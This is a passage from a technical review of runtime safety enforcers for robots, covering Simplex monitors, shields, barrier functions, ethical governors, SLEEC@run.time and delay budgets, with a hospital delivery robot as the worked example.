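- The designer sets an outer bound and a trigger threshold inside it. Crossing the threshold starts the recovery, and crossing the outer bound counts as a failure of the whole system.
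- The designer quantifies every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.
- The input manager reports the accuracy, precision, update rate and delay of each value it passes on.
- The switch accepts instructions only from the monitor, and exactly one controller supplies the output at any time.
- The system detects and handles failures of its own safety components.

The safety components also need a level of assurance set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that this level must match what the unproven function would have needed. A monitor with less assurance can't make up for a safety-critical planner that nobody has verified. Avoiding chattering and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate are only recommendations.

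The standard also limits where the aircraft may operate. The designer works out where each monitor can detect trouble (M₁, M₂ and so on) and where each recovery function can keep the system safe (R₁, R₂ and so on). The system may then operate only within

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The formula requires at least one working monitor and at least one working recovery function at every point. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner works everywhere except beside a glass wall, and stopping is safe everywhere except in a fire door. The robot must then avoid both places until someone adds another sensor or fallback. An assessor should also check that the monitor and the recovery function deal with the same hazard, because the formula doesn't. A battery monitor and an emergency brake would satisfy it, even though neither would stop the robot from hitting someone it had failed to detect.

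### Computing a shield

A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute in advance from a model and a formal rule. It allows only actions after which the robot will always have a safe action available. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute a shield by treating the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game. The robot chooses an action, the surroundings determine what happens next, and the robot loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

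Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a narrow passage with a waiting bay at each end. Staff may push an emergency bed into the passage from either side, and the robot must never block the bed. This invented game has four states: Bay, Corridor, Passage and Bed blocked.

| State | Robot's action | Where it may end up |
|---|---|---|
| Bay | Wait | Bay |
| Bay | Drive out | Corridor |
| Corridor | Return | Bay |
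| Corridor | Enter the passage | Passage |
| Passage | Go on | Bay or Bed blocked |
| Passage | Back out | Corridor or Bed blocked |

The calculation works backwards from the unsafe state.

1. Mark Bed blocked.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. Passage is one, because a bed may arrive whichever way the robot moves.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. Entering the passage from Corridor now leads to a marked state, but returning to the bay doesn't, so Corridor stays unmarked. So does Bay.

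The unmarked states, Bay and Corridor, form the winning region, a term from game theory. The shield allows every action that keeps the robot in that region, so it blocks only entering the passage. A check of only the current state would have let the robot in, because nothing is wrong until the bed arrives.

Engineers can apply a shield before or after the planner chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the planner a list of safe actions, so the planner must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It is easier to add to an existing robot, but it can disrupt learning unless the reward goes to the action the robot actually carried out.

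In this example, the shield stops the robot from ever using the passage, because in the game a bed could arrive at any moment. The hospital could make the shield more permissive by warning the robot of each bed early enough for it to finish crossing. It could also accept a small risk by using a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the robot, acting as safely as possible afterwards, would have a probability of at most ε of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

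That limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much higher. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10% over four steps and a risky action that has a 10% chance of failure each time. The shield allows the action at every step, because the robot could always be careful from then on. A robot that takes it four times has a 34% chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁴). Similarly, if a hospital sets ε for one crossing, the robot's total risk over a day of crossings can exceed ε.

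Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on simulated drones that learned to deliver packages on a grid. In one test, a second drone might try to hit the first. The shielded drone never broke the safety rule during training and learned in a fraction of the time. In another test, wind could push the drone towards buildings. The drone learned faster and performed better with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk than with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk, which made it take a longer route. These grids are far simpler than a hospital, and the researchers describe work on robots and self-driving cars as first steps.

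The main obstacle is the number of states. A robot with eight possible headings and five possible speeds on a floor plan of 10,000 squares has 400,000 possible states. Adding one person who could stand on any square makes 4 billion. The best current methods handle billions of states, partly by leaving out details that don't affect safety, but a second person would multiply the number by 10,000 again.

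Shields can enforce rules about sequences and deadlines if a finite record of events is enough to show that the robot broke the rule. For example, a shield can enforce "answer every request within five minutes" but not "reach the ward eventually". A shield computed from the conflicting Rules B and C would stop the planner from requesting entry without consent, because if an alarm followed ten seconds later, the robot would have no way to keep both rules. This would prevent the deadlock, but the hospital would still have to notice that its rules were badly written.

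### Adjusting a command with a barrier function

A control barrier function is a formula h for the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

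At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the planner's command u_des, it finds the permitted command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while satisfying the condition. If u_des is already acceptable, the filter does not change it.

The delivery robot brakes at a = 1.0 m/s². If it drives at speed v towards someone standing still at a distance d, a suitable margin is h = 2ad − v², which reaches zero when the robot has just enough room to stop. If u is the robot's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −2v(a + u). Putting this into the condition gives

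u ≤ γh/(2v) − a

With γ set to 1 per second and the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 4 | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 2 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.0 m | 1 | −0.5 m/s² (brake at half strength) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² (brake fully) |

With the filter, the robot starts to slow down at 1.5 m and brakes gently, whereas the Simplex version drives at full speed until 0.7 m and then brakes hard. With γ = 4, the filter would not intervene until 0.75 m. Patients may well prefer the gentler approach, but in a busy corridor the robot would often drive slowly.

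Choosing h is the hard part. Its rate of change must contain the acceleration, because otherwise the condition puts no limit on the command that the filter is supposed to control. The distance d doesn't work as a margin because its rate of change is just −v. The robot must also be able to satisfy the condition with the brakes it has. The margin above meets this requirement, because full braking always stops it from shrinking. For a robot with many joints, finding a margin that does so can be very difficult. The standard method also needs equations of motion in which the command appears linearly, so that the optimisation is quick to solve.

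Hobbs and colleagues compared two switching filters and two barrier filters on a simulated car that accelerated towards a wall, with ten control updates per second. The barrier filters were slightly more cautious and intervened more smoothly. One switching filter simulated its backup manoeuvre at each step, and the simulated path crossed the safety limit because the filter checked it only after trying out the next command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a buffer to deal with this.

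### Choosing a design

| | Simplex | Shield | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | How the robot moves under the safe controller, and the worst that any command could do | A finite list of states, actions and possible outcomes | Equations of motion and a formula for the margin |
| Work in advance | Find the safe set, or build a backup to simulate | Solve the game | Find a margin that the robot can always maintain |
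| Work at run time | A quick lookup, or a simulation | A quick lookup | A small optimisation |
| Permissiveness | Full freedom until the switch, then none | Every action that the model shows to be safe | Earlier but smaller changes |
| Rules it suits | Physical limits, such as distance or battery charge | Sequences, deadlines and choices between actions | Physical limits that change smoothly |

Simplex suits a robot with a trustworthy backup behaviour and a planner that nobody can analyse. A shield is better for rules about what the robot may do and in what order, as long as the model stays small. Barrier functions work well when the engineers know accurately how the robot moves and hard braking would itself be a problem.

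The delivery robot could use all three. A shield could apply Rule B to the planner's choices, and a barrier function could apply Rule A to the robot's speed. The robot would also need a safe controller for when the optimisation has no solution, and a fallback for when something pushes it out of the shield's winning region.

### When the planner and monitor share a fault

If the planner and the monitor rely on the same scanner and that scanner misses a person, the planner will drive towards that person and the monitor will allow it. The proofs don't cover this case. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known bounds, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

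Suppose the planner misses one person in 1,000 encounters and the monitor misses one in 100 (both figures are invented). If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. If they share a scanner and every planner miss comes from a scanner problem that also blinds the monitor, both miss the person once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor adds nothing. If only one in 20 of the planner's misses has a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare from a window, both fail about six times in 100,000 encounters, six times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

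A monitor drawn as a separate box in a diagram can still depend on the same components as the system it checks. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case must examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. *Safe-ROS* (2025), for example, describes a separate safety system, with formally verified logic, built to stop a nuclear inspection robot when it came too close to an obstacle. In the tested version, the safety system ran on the same hardware as the main software and used some of the same ROS packages. The design allows for separate hardware and sensors, but the test did not include them.

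Running two copies of the same software doesn't help much either, because both contain the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. The delivery robot's planner could use cameras, while the monitor uses a laser scanner and has its own processor and power supply. The cameras and the scanner might still both miss a glass door, so testers should look for objects and conditions that make both fail.

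A monitor that acts on bad data can also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation sensor could make the F-16's rescue system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The aircraft therefore has other monitors that block a rescue when they detect a failed sensor. This leaves the pilot in control, but the delivery robot has no pilot, so switching off its monitor would leave an unproven planner in control. The robot therefore has to use its fallback if the monitor's own sensor fails.

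## Enforcers built for ethical rules

Rule B depends on consent and alarms, which no distance sensor can measure. Its alarm clause also requires the robot to act as well as to hold back. Researchers have built three kinds of enforcer for such rules. The first blocks or alters actions that break a written constraint. The second predicts the outcome of each possible action and picks the least harmful one. The third builds the ethical limit into the planner, so the whole plan must satisfy it.

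### Blocking actions that break a constraint

Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first working system for ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin's ethical governor sits between a military robot's decision layer and its actuators, and works in four steps to examine every proposal to use lethal force.

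1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. If no order requires the attack, it blocks the attack as well.
4. It looks for the weapon and release position that would cause the least collateral damage. If even the best choice would do too much harm for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

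Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone that proposed to attack every enemy it identified. When the drone found soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. When it found a convoy near a hospital and an apartment building, the governor moved the release point so that neither building would be damaged, but allowed the attack even though it might kill people in a nearby taxi. That risk was within the limit on collateral damage that a table set for a target of that importance. The table's values were hypothetical, and somebody would have to choose and defend the values for a real system.

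The rest of the process depends on the first step, identifying the target. The design gives each identification a degree of certainty and compares it with a threshold set before the mission, but in the tests, the system received the target information in advance. Dennis and Fisher point out that the designers called accurate identification "a major assumption".

Shim and Arkin (2015) applied the idea to health care in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers can misread them and treat them with less respect. This governor monitors the conversation between patient and caregiver instead of another part of the robot's software. It looks for cues such as raised voices, then chooses a remark or gesture to protect the dignity of both people. A raised voice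 may mean anger, or only that the patient is hard of hearing, so this version also depends on reading the situation correctly. In the evaluation, the researchers showed videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or over and asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate. They didn't test whether the governor could read situations correctly in a real clinic.

### Predicting outcomes and ranking them

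In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a "consequence engine" that can make a robot help people, which a governor that only blocks actions can't do. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, predicts what would happen to the robot and any person nearby, and scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

Their example has a robot and a person both heading towards a hole:

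| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the person. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is less dangerous to the person than a fall. An enforcer that banned all contact with people would have blocked the only action that could help.

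Winfield and colleagues tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, using a second robot in place of the person. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square, and only the ethical robot had its location. To rescue the other robot, the ethical robot drove into its path and triggered its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

The engine ran every half second on a laptop. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 possible moves. The published version scored these moves by a weighted sum of closeness to the goal and danger to each robot, using weights that prioritized the "human".

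| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Ethical robot alone | It avoided the hole in every run |
| One other robot in danger | It rescued the other robot in every run |
| Two other robots in danger, 33 runs | It rescued both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

Winfield (2014) gives the counts for the last trial in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. In the 14 complete failures, the robot had enough time to save one of the others, but Winfield says that it "dithers". It started towards one, detected the danger to the second, changed direction, and reached neither in time.

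The team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between two equal rescues, partly because they thought ethicists should make that choice. But the robot also failed because its controller kept no memory of earlier decisions and its scoring didn't favour finishing a rescue that had already begun. Many of its successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes put one robot in danger slightly earlier, which gave the ethical robot time to save it.

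Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built a second version on humanoid robots. Its engine ran about once a second and compared at most five destinations. It worked out where the "human" robot was going from the direction of its gaze, and scored the human's safety as

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the danger, in metres. The score is close to 1 well away from the danger, 0.5 at 25 cm, and close to 0 at the danger itself. If an action would bring the score to 0.75 or below, the engine ignored the robot's own safety and any orders it had received. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when nobody needed help, entered danger when ordered to, approached danger to stop the human, and put off an order until it had made the human safe.

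This version changes the robot's destination only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2, so small measurement errors don't make it switch back and forth. The margin doesn't solve the problem of choosing between two rescues, which Vanderelst and Winfield did not test. If both rescues score the same, neither leads by 0.2, and the robot may continue towards its original goal. A better rule would pick one at random and abandon it only if the other became clearly more urgent.

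Both versions had two aids that a hospital robot wouldn't have: an external tracking system that measured every robot's position, and "humans" that followed simple programs the engine could predict. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking to examine a simplified version of the engine's choices. But even a correct choice can fail if a real person doesn't turn aside as the simulation predicts.

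### Planning under an ethical constraint

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein criticise ethical governors as "myopic" because such governors consider only the immediate reaction at each step. Their own method chooses a policy, a plan for what the robot will do in every state it might reach.

The method starts from a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the robot's possible states and actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each step. A standard planner looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, V^π. The ethical version solves

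maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where ρ is a test that the policy as a whole must pass. If no policy passes, the developers find out before the robot starts work. If some do, they can measure how much reward the ethical limit costs, which Svegliato and colleagues call the price of morality.

They turn three moral theories into simple tests:

| Theory | Test for the policy |
|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It never risks entering a forbidden state |
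| Prima facie duties | Its expected total penalty for neglected duties stays within a limit |
| Virtue ethics | Every action matches an example set by a good person |

Each test becomes a constraint in a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The program works with μ(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. For a forbidden state f, the constraint is

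T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0 for every s and a

This means that either the action can't lead to the forbidden state, or the robot never takes it.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on simulated self-driving cars making three journeys across a city. Each car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it, and each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the unrestricted plan's value.

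| Ethical limit | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Never speed, and slow down near many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, strictest penalty limit | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, middle limit | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, loosest limit | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Follow cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Follow cautious examples, and avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

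Two rows are identical even though they represent different moral theories. The rules from both theories forbid speeding and driving at the speed limit near many pedestrians, so they apparently lead to the same driving.

The researchers also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts used the ethical framework, every resulting policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they changed the rewards instead, most of the policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Using the framework also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. This is a small study, but it supports keeping ethical limits separate from the reward for doing the job.

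The guarantee has two weaknesses. It assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in and that the model's probabilities are right. It also limits neglected duties only on average, so a limit of one violation per night would allow four violations on one night in four and none on the others.

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extend the method to principles that explicitly weigh the interests of several people. They find that the computation needed to generate the constraints can grow exponentially with the number of people.

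### One action or the whole plan

Suppose the hospital lets the delivery robot enter a patient's room at most twice a night. A filter that judges each entry separately would allow any number of them. A filter that counts entries would block the third, even if the robot was bringing the patient's medicine. A planner that considers the whole night could combine two less important deliveries and keep an entry free for the medicine.

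Judging the whole plan is better than judging each action when harms build up or when a choice closes off later options. The consequence engine falls between the two approaches. It predicts outcomes 10 seconds ahead but chooses again from scratch at every cycle, and its dithering shows how a series of individually reasonable choices can add up to a bad course of action.

Checking actions one at a time has practical advantages, though. The check can use the latest sensor readings, while a plan may be based on a model that was wrong from the start. If the hospital adds a rule, engineers can update the check without solving the whole planning problem again.

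It makes sense for the delivery robot's planner to treat consent and the limit on entries as constraints, and for a separate enforcer to still check each entry at the door, because a patient may have withdrawn consent since the planner made its plan. The enforcer must also be able to propose actions. If an alarm gives the robot a duty to enter a room and the planner never suggests entering, a veto can't make the robot go in. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed could only veto or rank the planner's suggestions.

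### How SLEEC@run.time works

SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer that De Sanctis and colleagues built for a care robot, can start actions as well as restrict them. It runs a MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge).

1. **Monitor.** It collects readings from the robot and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, it runs an executable model of the rules to see which ones apply.
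3. **Plan.** The same model produces the robot's duties, with any delay, deadline or substitute action.
4. **Execute.** It translates each duty into tasks and sends them to the robot's own behaviour manager, which carries them out in place of what it had planned.

The shared knowledge links sensor readings to conditions, and links duties to things the robot can do. Staff can replace the rule model while the system is running, without changing the robot's main software. This is useful when a ward changes its policy, but the hospital must control who can upload a new model.

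The robot works in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, and its nine rules apply at different times of day:

| Time | Rules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 3 | Greeting the patient, privacy, and a room that is too warm |
| During training | 2 | Rest, encouragement and physical problems |
| Any time | 2 | Requests for personal data, and for food between meals |
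| Mealtimes | 2 | Patients who aren't ready to eat, and requests for food outside the diet |

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out the expected duties for each. The enforcer produced those duties in every case. A small mobile robot supplied the simulated conditions and received the duties over Wi-Fi, while the enforcer ran on a separate workstation.

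| Part measured | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loop, from a change in conditions to the robot receiving a duty | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |
| Analysis and planning, including the rule engine | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Rule engine alone | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |

The rule engine took very little of the time. Most of the rest probably went to passing messages between programs and updating stored data. The maximum for analysis and planning is higher than that for the whole loop because the whole-loop figures count only changes that produced a duty. The 297 ms case produced no duty, so it didn't delay the robot in the test. But in a busier setting, a second change could arrive during those 297 ms and have to wait.

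De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial rule sets, with up to 1,200 clauses each, and ran 50 tests on each set. A clause is either a rule's default duty or one of its "unless" parts. The rule engine's running time grew roughly as the number of clauses to the power of 2.07, so doubling the clauses roughly quadruples the time. It averaged 15 ms for a set about the size of the largest published one they found (39 rules) and stayed below 300 ms for sets of up to about 300 clauses.

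These times are short enough for Rule B, which gives the robot 20 seconds to respond to an alarm. But the longest delay, 104 ms, would use up about a third of the delivery robot's 0.3 s response time, so Rule A should stay in a faster check close to the motors.

### What those tests leave out

The 750 matches show that the software follows its rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. Under one of the mealtime rules, for example, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, but if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

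Because SLEEC@run.time uses the chained form of "unless", the last clause applies only to patients in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets a reminder to eat, and the test would count this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues revised the rules after interviewing each of four experts. A nurse might have noticed the problem, but all four experts were academics in computing fields who had published on SLEEC rules.

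The test program also supplied every condition directly, so the robot never had to detect anything. In real use it would have to recognise distress, count exercise repetitions, and infer from smartwatch data whether somebody was in REM sleep. The 76.1 ms doesn't include the time this detection would take, and the perfect score doesn't measure how often it would be wrong.

The measurements also stop when the robot receives a duty, so they leave out the time it takes to act on it. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot must reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing. A robot carrying a tray may need several seconds to put it down before it can help anyone.

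They also tried the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, but with only one of the nine rules, and the prototype did not implement timed duties. Two of the rules need them. The one they tried tells the robot to wait a minute before showing the next exercise. The other gives the robot five minutes to wake a patient before it must alert a nurse. If the enforcer can't track that deadline, the nurse might not find out that the patient hasn't woken up.

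Other open questions include what the robot does if the Wi-Fi link to its enforcer fails, or if a condition changes while it is carrying out a duty. No patients took part, so nobody yet knows whether people would find the robot's behaviour considerate.

### Learning to recognise unacceptable actions

A perfect score is much harder to achieve when the enforcer has to judge for itself whether an action is acceptable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on written examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their governor reads a description of a robot arm's task and calculates a risk score:

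R = 0.6 p + 0.2 U + 0.2 V

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the task is unacceptable, U is the model's uncertainty, and V is the variance of its two probabilities. If R reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The last two terms partly cancel because the variance is highest when the model is most certain.

The model judged about 73% of the test descriptions correctly. It wrongly accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about one in three, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error rose on new examples but fell on the training examples, a sign that it was memorising them.

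These results aren't directly comparable with the 750 out of 750 for SLEEC@run.time. De Sanctis and colleagues gave their enforcer the facts and tested whether it applied the rules, while the robot-arm study tested whether a model could recognise unacceptable behaviour from text. Neither tested whether a robot could recognise an ethically important situation through its own sensors. The robot-arm study used only simulated tasks, and a short description such as "hand over the cup" doesn't specify whether the cup is full of boiling water. Enforcers for robots that take their plans from language models face the same difficulty.

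At present, a learned model that misses one unacceptable action in three should not make the final decision. It could still supplement fixed rules, for example by referring cases they don't cover to a member of staff.

### An ethical black box

Winfield and colleagues studied videos of the runs to find out why their robot had failed to rescue anyone. A hospital may have no video, and a video doesn't show what the robot's software calculated. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state so that investigators could work out what the robot did and why. Dennis and Fisher cite it as a way to reconstruct a decision after something has gone wrong.

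For an enforcer, the record has to cover each step from the sensor reading to the action. If the delivery robot refuses to enter a room, an entry might look like this, with invented values:

| What the box records | Example |
|---|---|
| Readings and their age | No consent in the patient's record, copied 4 minutes ago; alarm system last heard from 1 second ago |
| Conditions | Consent missing: yes; alarm in room: no |
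| Rule and version | Rule B, default ban, version 12 |
| Planner's request | Enter the room at 14:00:00 |
| Enforcer's decision | Block entry until 14:01:00 |
| What the robot did | Waited outside the door |

Each row helps locate a different fault. If the patient had given consent three minutes earlier, the copied record was out of date. If the conditions were right and the decision was wrong, the fault is in the rule or the software that applies it. If the robot went in anyway, a command bypassed the enforcer and reached the motors.

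The decisions of some enforcers are easier to record than those of others. Arkin's governor stores a plain-language description with each constraint, so it can report which one blocked an action. SLEEC@run.time already keeps logs for debugging and manual inspection. A consequence engine would have to record the predicted outcome and score of every option, including rejected ones. For the constrained planner of Svegliato and colleagues, an action may make sense only as part of the whole policy, so the record would also have to include the model and limits that produced the policy.

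The delivery robot's log creates a privacy risk because it would record which patients refused entry, when alarms went off, and who was in the room. The hospital would have to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it, and should store it where a fault in the enforcer can't erase it.

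## Deciding on late data

A check can apply its rule correctly and still allow a collision, because the scene has changed since the sensors measured it. During its 0.3 s response time, the delivery robot travels 0.3 m and a person walking towards it covers almost half a metre. Engineers can make the robot keep extra distance to allow for movement during the longest delay, or they can have it work out every situation it might now be in and choose an action that is safe in all of them. Both methods require knowing the longest possible delay.

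### Building a delay budget

A delay budget sets a maximum time for each stage between an event and the robot's reaction. The delivery robot's 0.3 s could divide like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | What takes the time | Typical | Longest allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Waiting for the next laser scan | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Processing | Finding people in the scan | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Transmission | Sending the result to the monitor | 2 ms | 10 ms |
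| Checking | Waiting for the next check, then for the safe controller to run | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Actuation | Turning the command into braking | 15 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | | 147 ms | 300 ms |

Most of this time is waiting, which engineers can easily forget to count. Someone may step into the corridor just after a scan, and the scanner then takes up to 40 ms to start another. The check runs every 100 ms and can take two periods, or 200 ms. A faster processor would therefore save little, but running the check twice as often would save up to 100 ms.

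Rule A has to use the right-hand column. If engineers planned for the typical 147 ms delay, the robot would start braking about 0.15 m too late in the slowest cases. Those cases may also be more likely in a crowded corridor, where the software has more people to find and late braking is more dangerous.

Setting each stage's limit at its 99th percentile, so that it finishes on time in 99% of cycles, doesn't solve this. If the five delays are independent, at least one stage overruns in about 5% of cycles. The other stages often finish early enough to make up for it, but not when one cause, such as an overloaded processor, slows them all. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that two industrial safety standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, require reaction times to include worst-case execution times and account for hardware faults.

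### Enforcing a deadline

Even a long series of timing measurements can miss the slowest case. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe how to enforce a time limit instead of relying on measurements alone.

Programs on a robot usually share a processor, and a common scheduling method gives priority to those that run most often. Under this method, every program is guaranteed to finish before its next turn if together they need no more than about 69% of the processor's time. Engineers can rely on this only if they know the longest time each program can take. A program that overruns sends its own command late and delays the programs with lower priority.

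The operating system can protect the other programs by pausing any program that has used up its time. De Niza and colleagues handle the paused program's late command by adding a "temporal enforcer", a small piece of verified code that runs just before the deadline and issues a simple safe command. The schedule has to reserve time for this code as well.

In a test, a small drone had to stay inside a virtual fence. A logic solver checked each movement command, but the researchers never managed to guarantee a maximum time for these checks. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. The safety check itself was the slow part in this test, so a delay budget has to include the time it takes.

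The late command, calculated from old readings, may still arrive after the drone starts to hover. De Niza and colleagues let each application decide whether to use it. The delivery robot should discard it and wait for a command based on newer data.

### How RSS turns delay into distance

Researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS turns a driver's duty of care into minimum distances and required responses. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, derives the minimum distance for a car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the following car accelerates for its whole response time.

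1. During the response time ρ, the following car covers v_r ρ at its current speed v_r.
2. Accelerating at up to a_max adds ½ a_max ρ².
3. The car is now moving at v_r + a_max ρ. If it brakes at a rate of at least a_brake,min, it needs up to (v_r + a_max ρ)² / 2a_brake,min to stop.
4. The lead car, which started at speed v_f, moves forward by at least v_f² / 2a_brake,max before it stops, so this distance comes off the total.

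The gap must therefore be larger than

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / 2a_brake,min − v_f² / 2a_brake,max)

When the gap is too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The following car must start braking at a_brake,min or harder within ρ, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Until it has to brake, it may do anything within its normal limits, because the formula already assumes that it accelerates as hard as those limits allow.

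The proof uses the fact that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the following car stops, provided that the lead car can brake harder than the following car has to. If the cars don't collide at either moment, they don't collide in between. The guarantee also depends on correct values for speed and braking.

The next table applies the formula to two cars at 50 km/h. It uses Hasuo's example values of 2 m/s² for the following car's acceleration, 4 m/s² for its braking and 8 m/s² for the lead car's braking. The two response times come from a study of remote driving software, described below.

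| Part of the distance | ρ = 0.319 s | ρ = 0.450 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the current speed | 4.43 m | 6.25 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Braking | 26.38 m | 27.34 m |
| Lead car's braking distance | −12.06 m | −12.06 m |
| Minimum gap | 18.9 m | 21.7 m |

The extra 0.131 s adds 2.9 m to the gap, although a car at 50 km/h covers only 1.8 m in that time. The other 1.1 m is needed because the car may be speeding up during the delay and would then take longer to stop.

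The response time has to start when the sensors measure the gap. If engineers start it when the software reads the measurement, they leave out the age of the data. At 50 km/h, leaving out 0.1 s makes the minimum gap about 2.2 m too short.

### How far to stay from a walking person

For industrial robots near people, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a similar formula:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

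For Rule A, we assume a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), another standard, ISO 13855, sets this walking speed. The robot takes 1.0 s to stop from full speed.

| Term | Meaning | Value for Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) = 2.08 m |
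| S_r | Distance the robot travels before braking | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| S_s | Robot's braking distance | 0.50 m |
| C | Distance a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | 0 m (assumed) |
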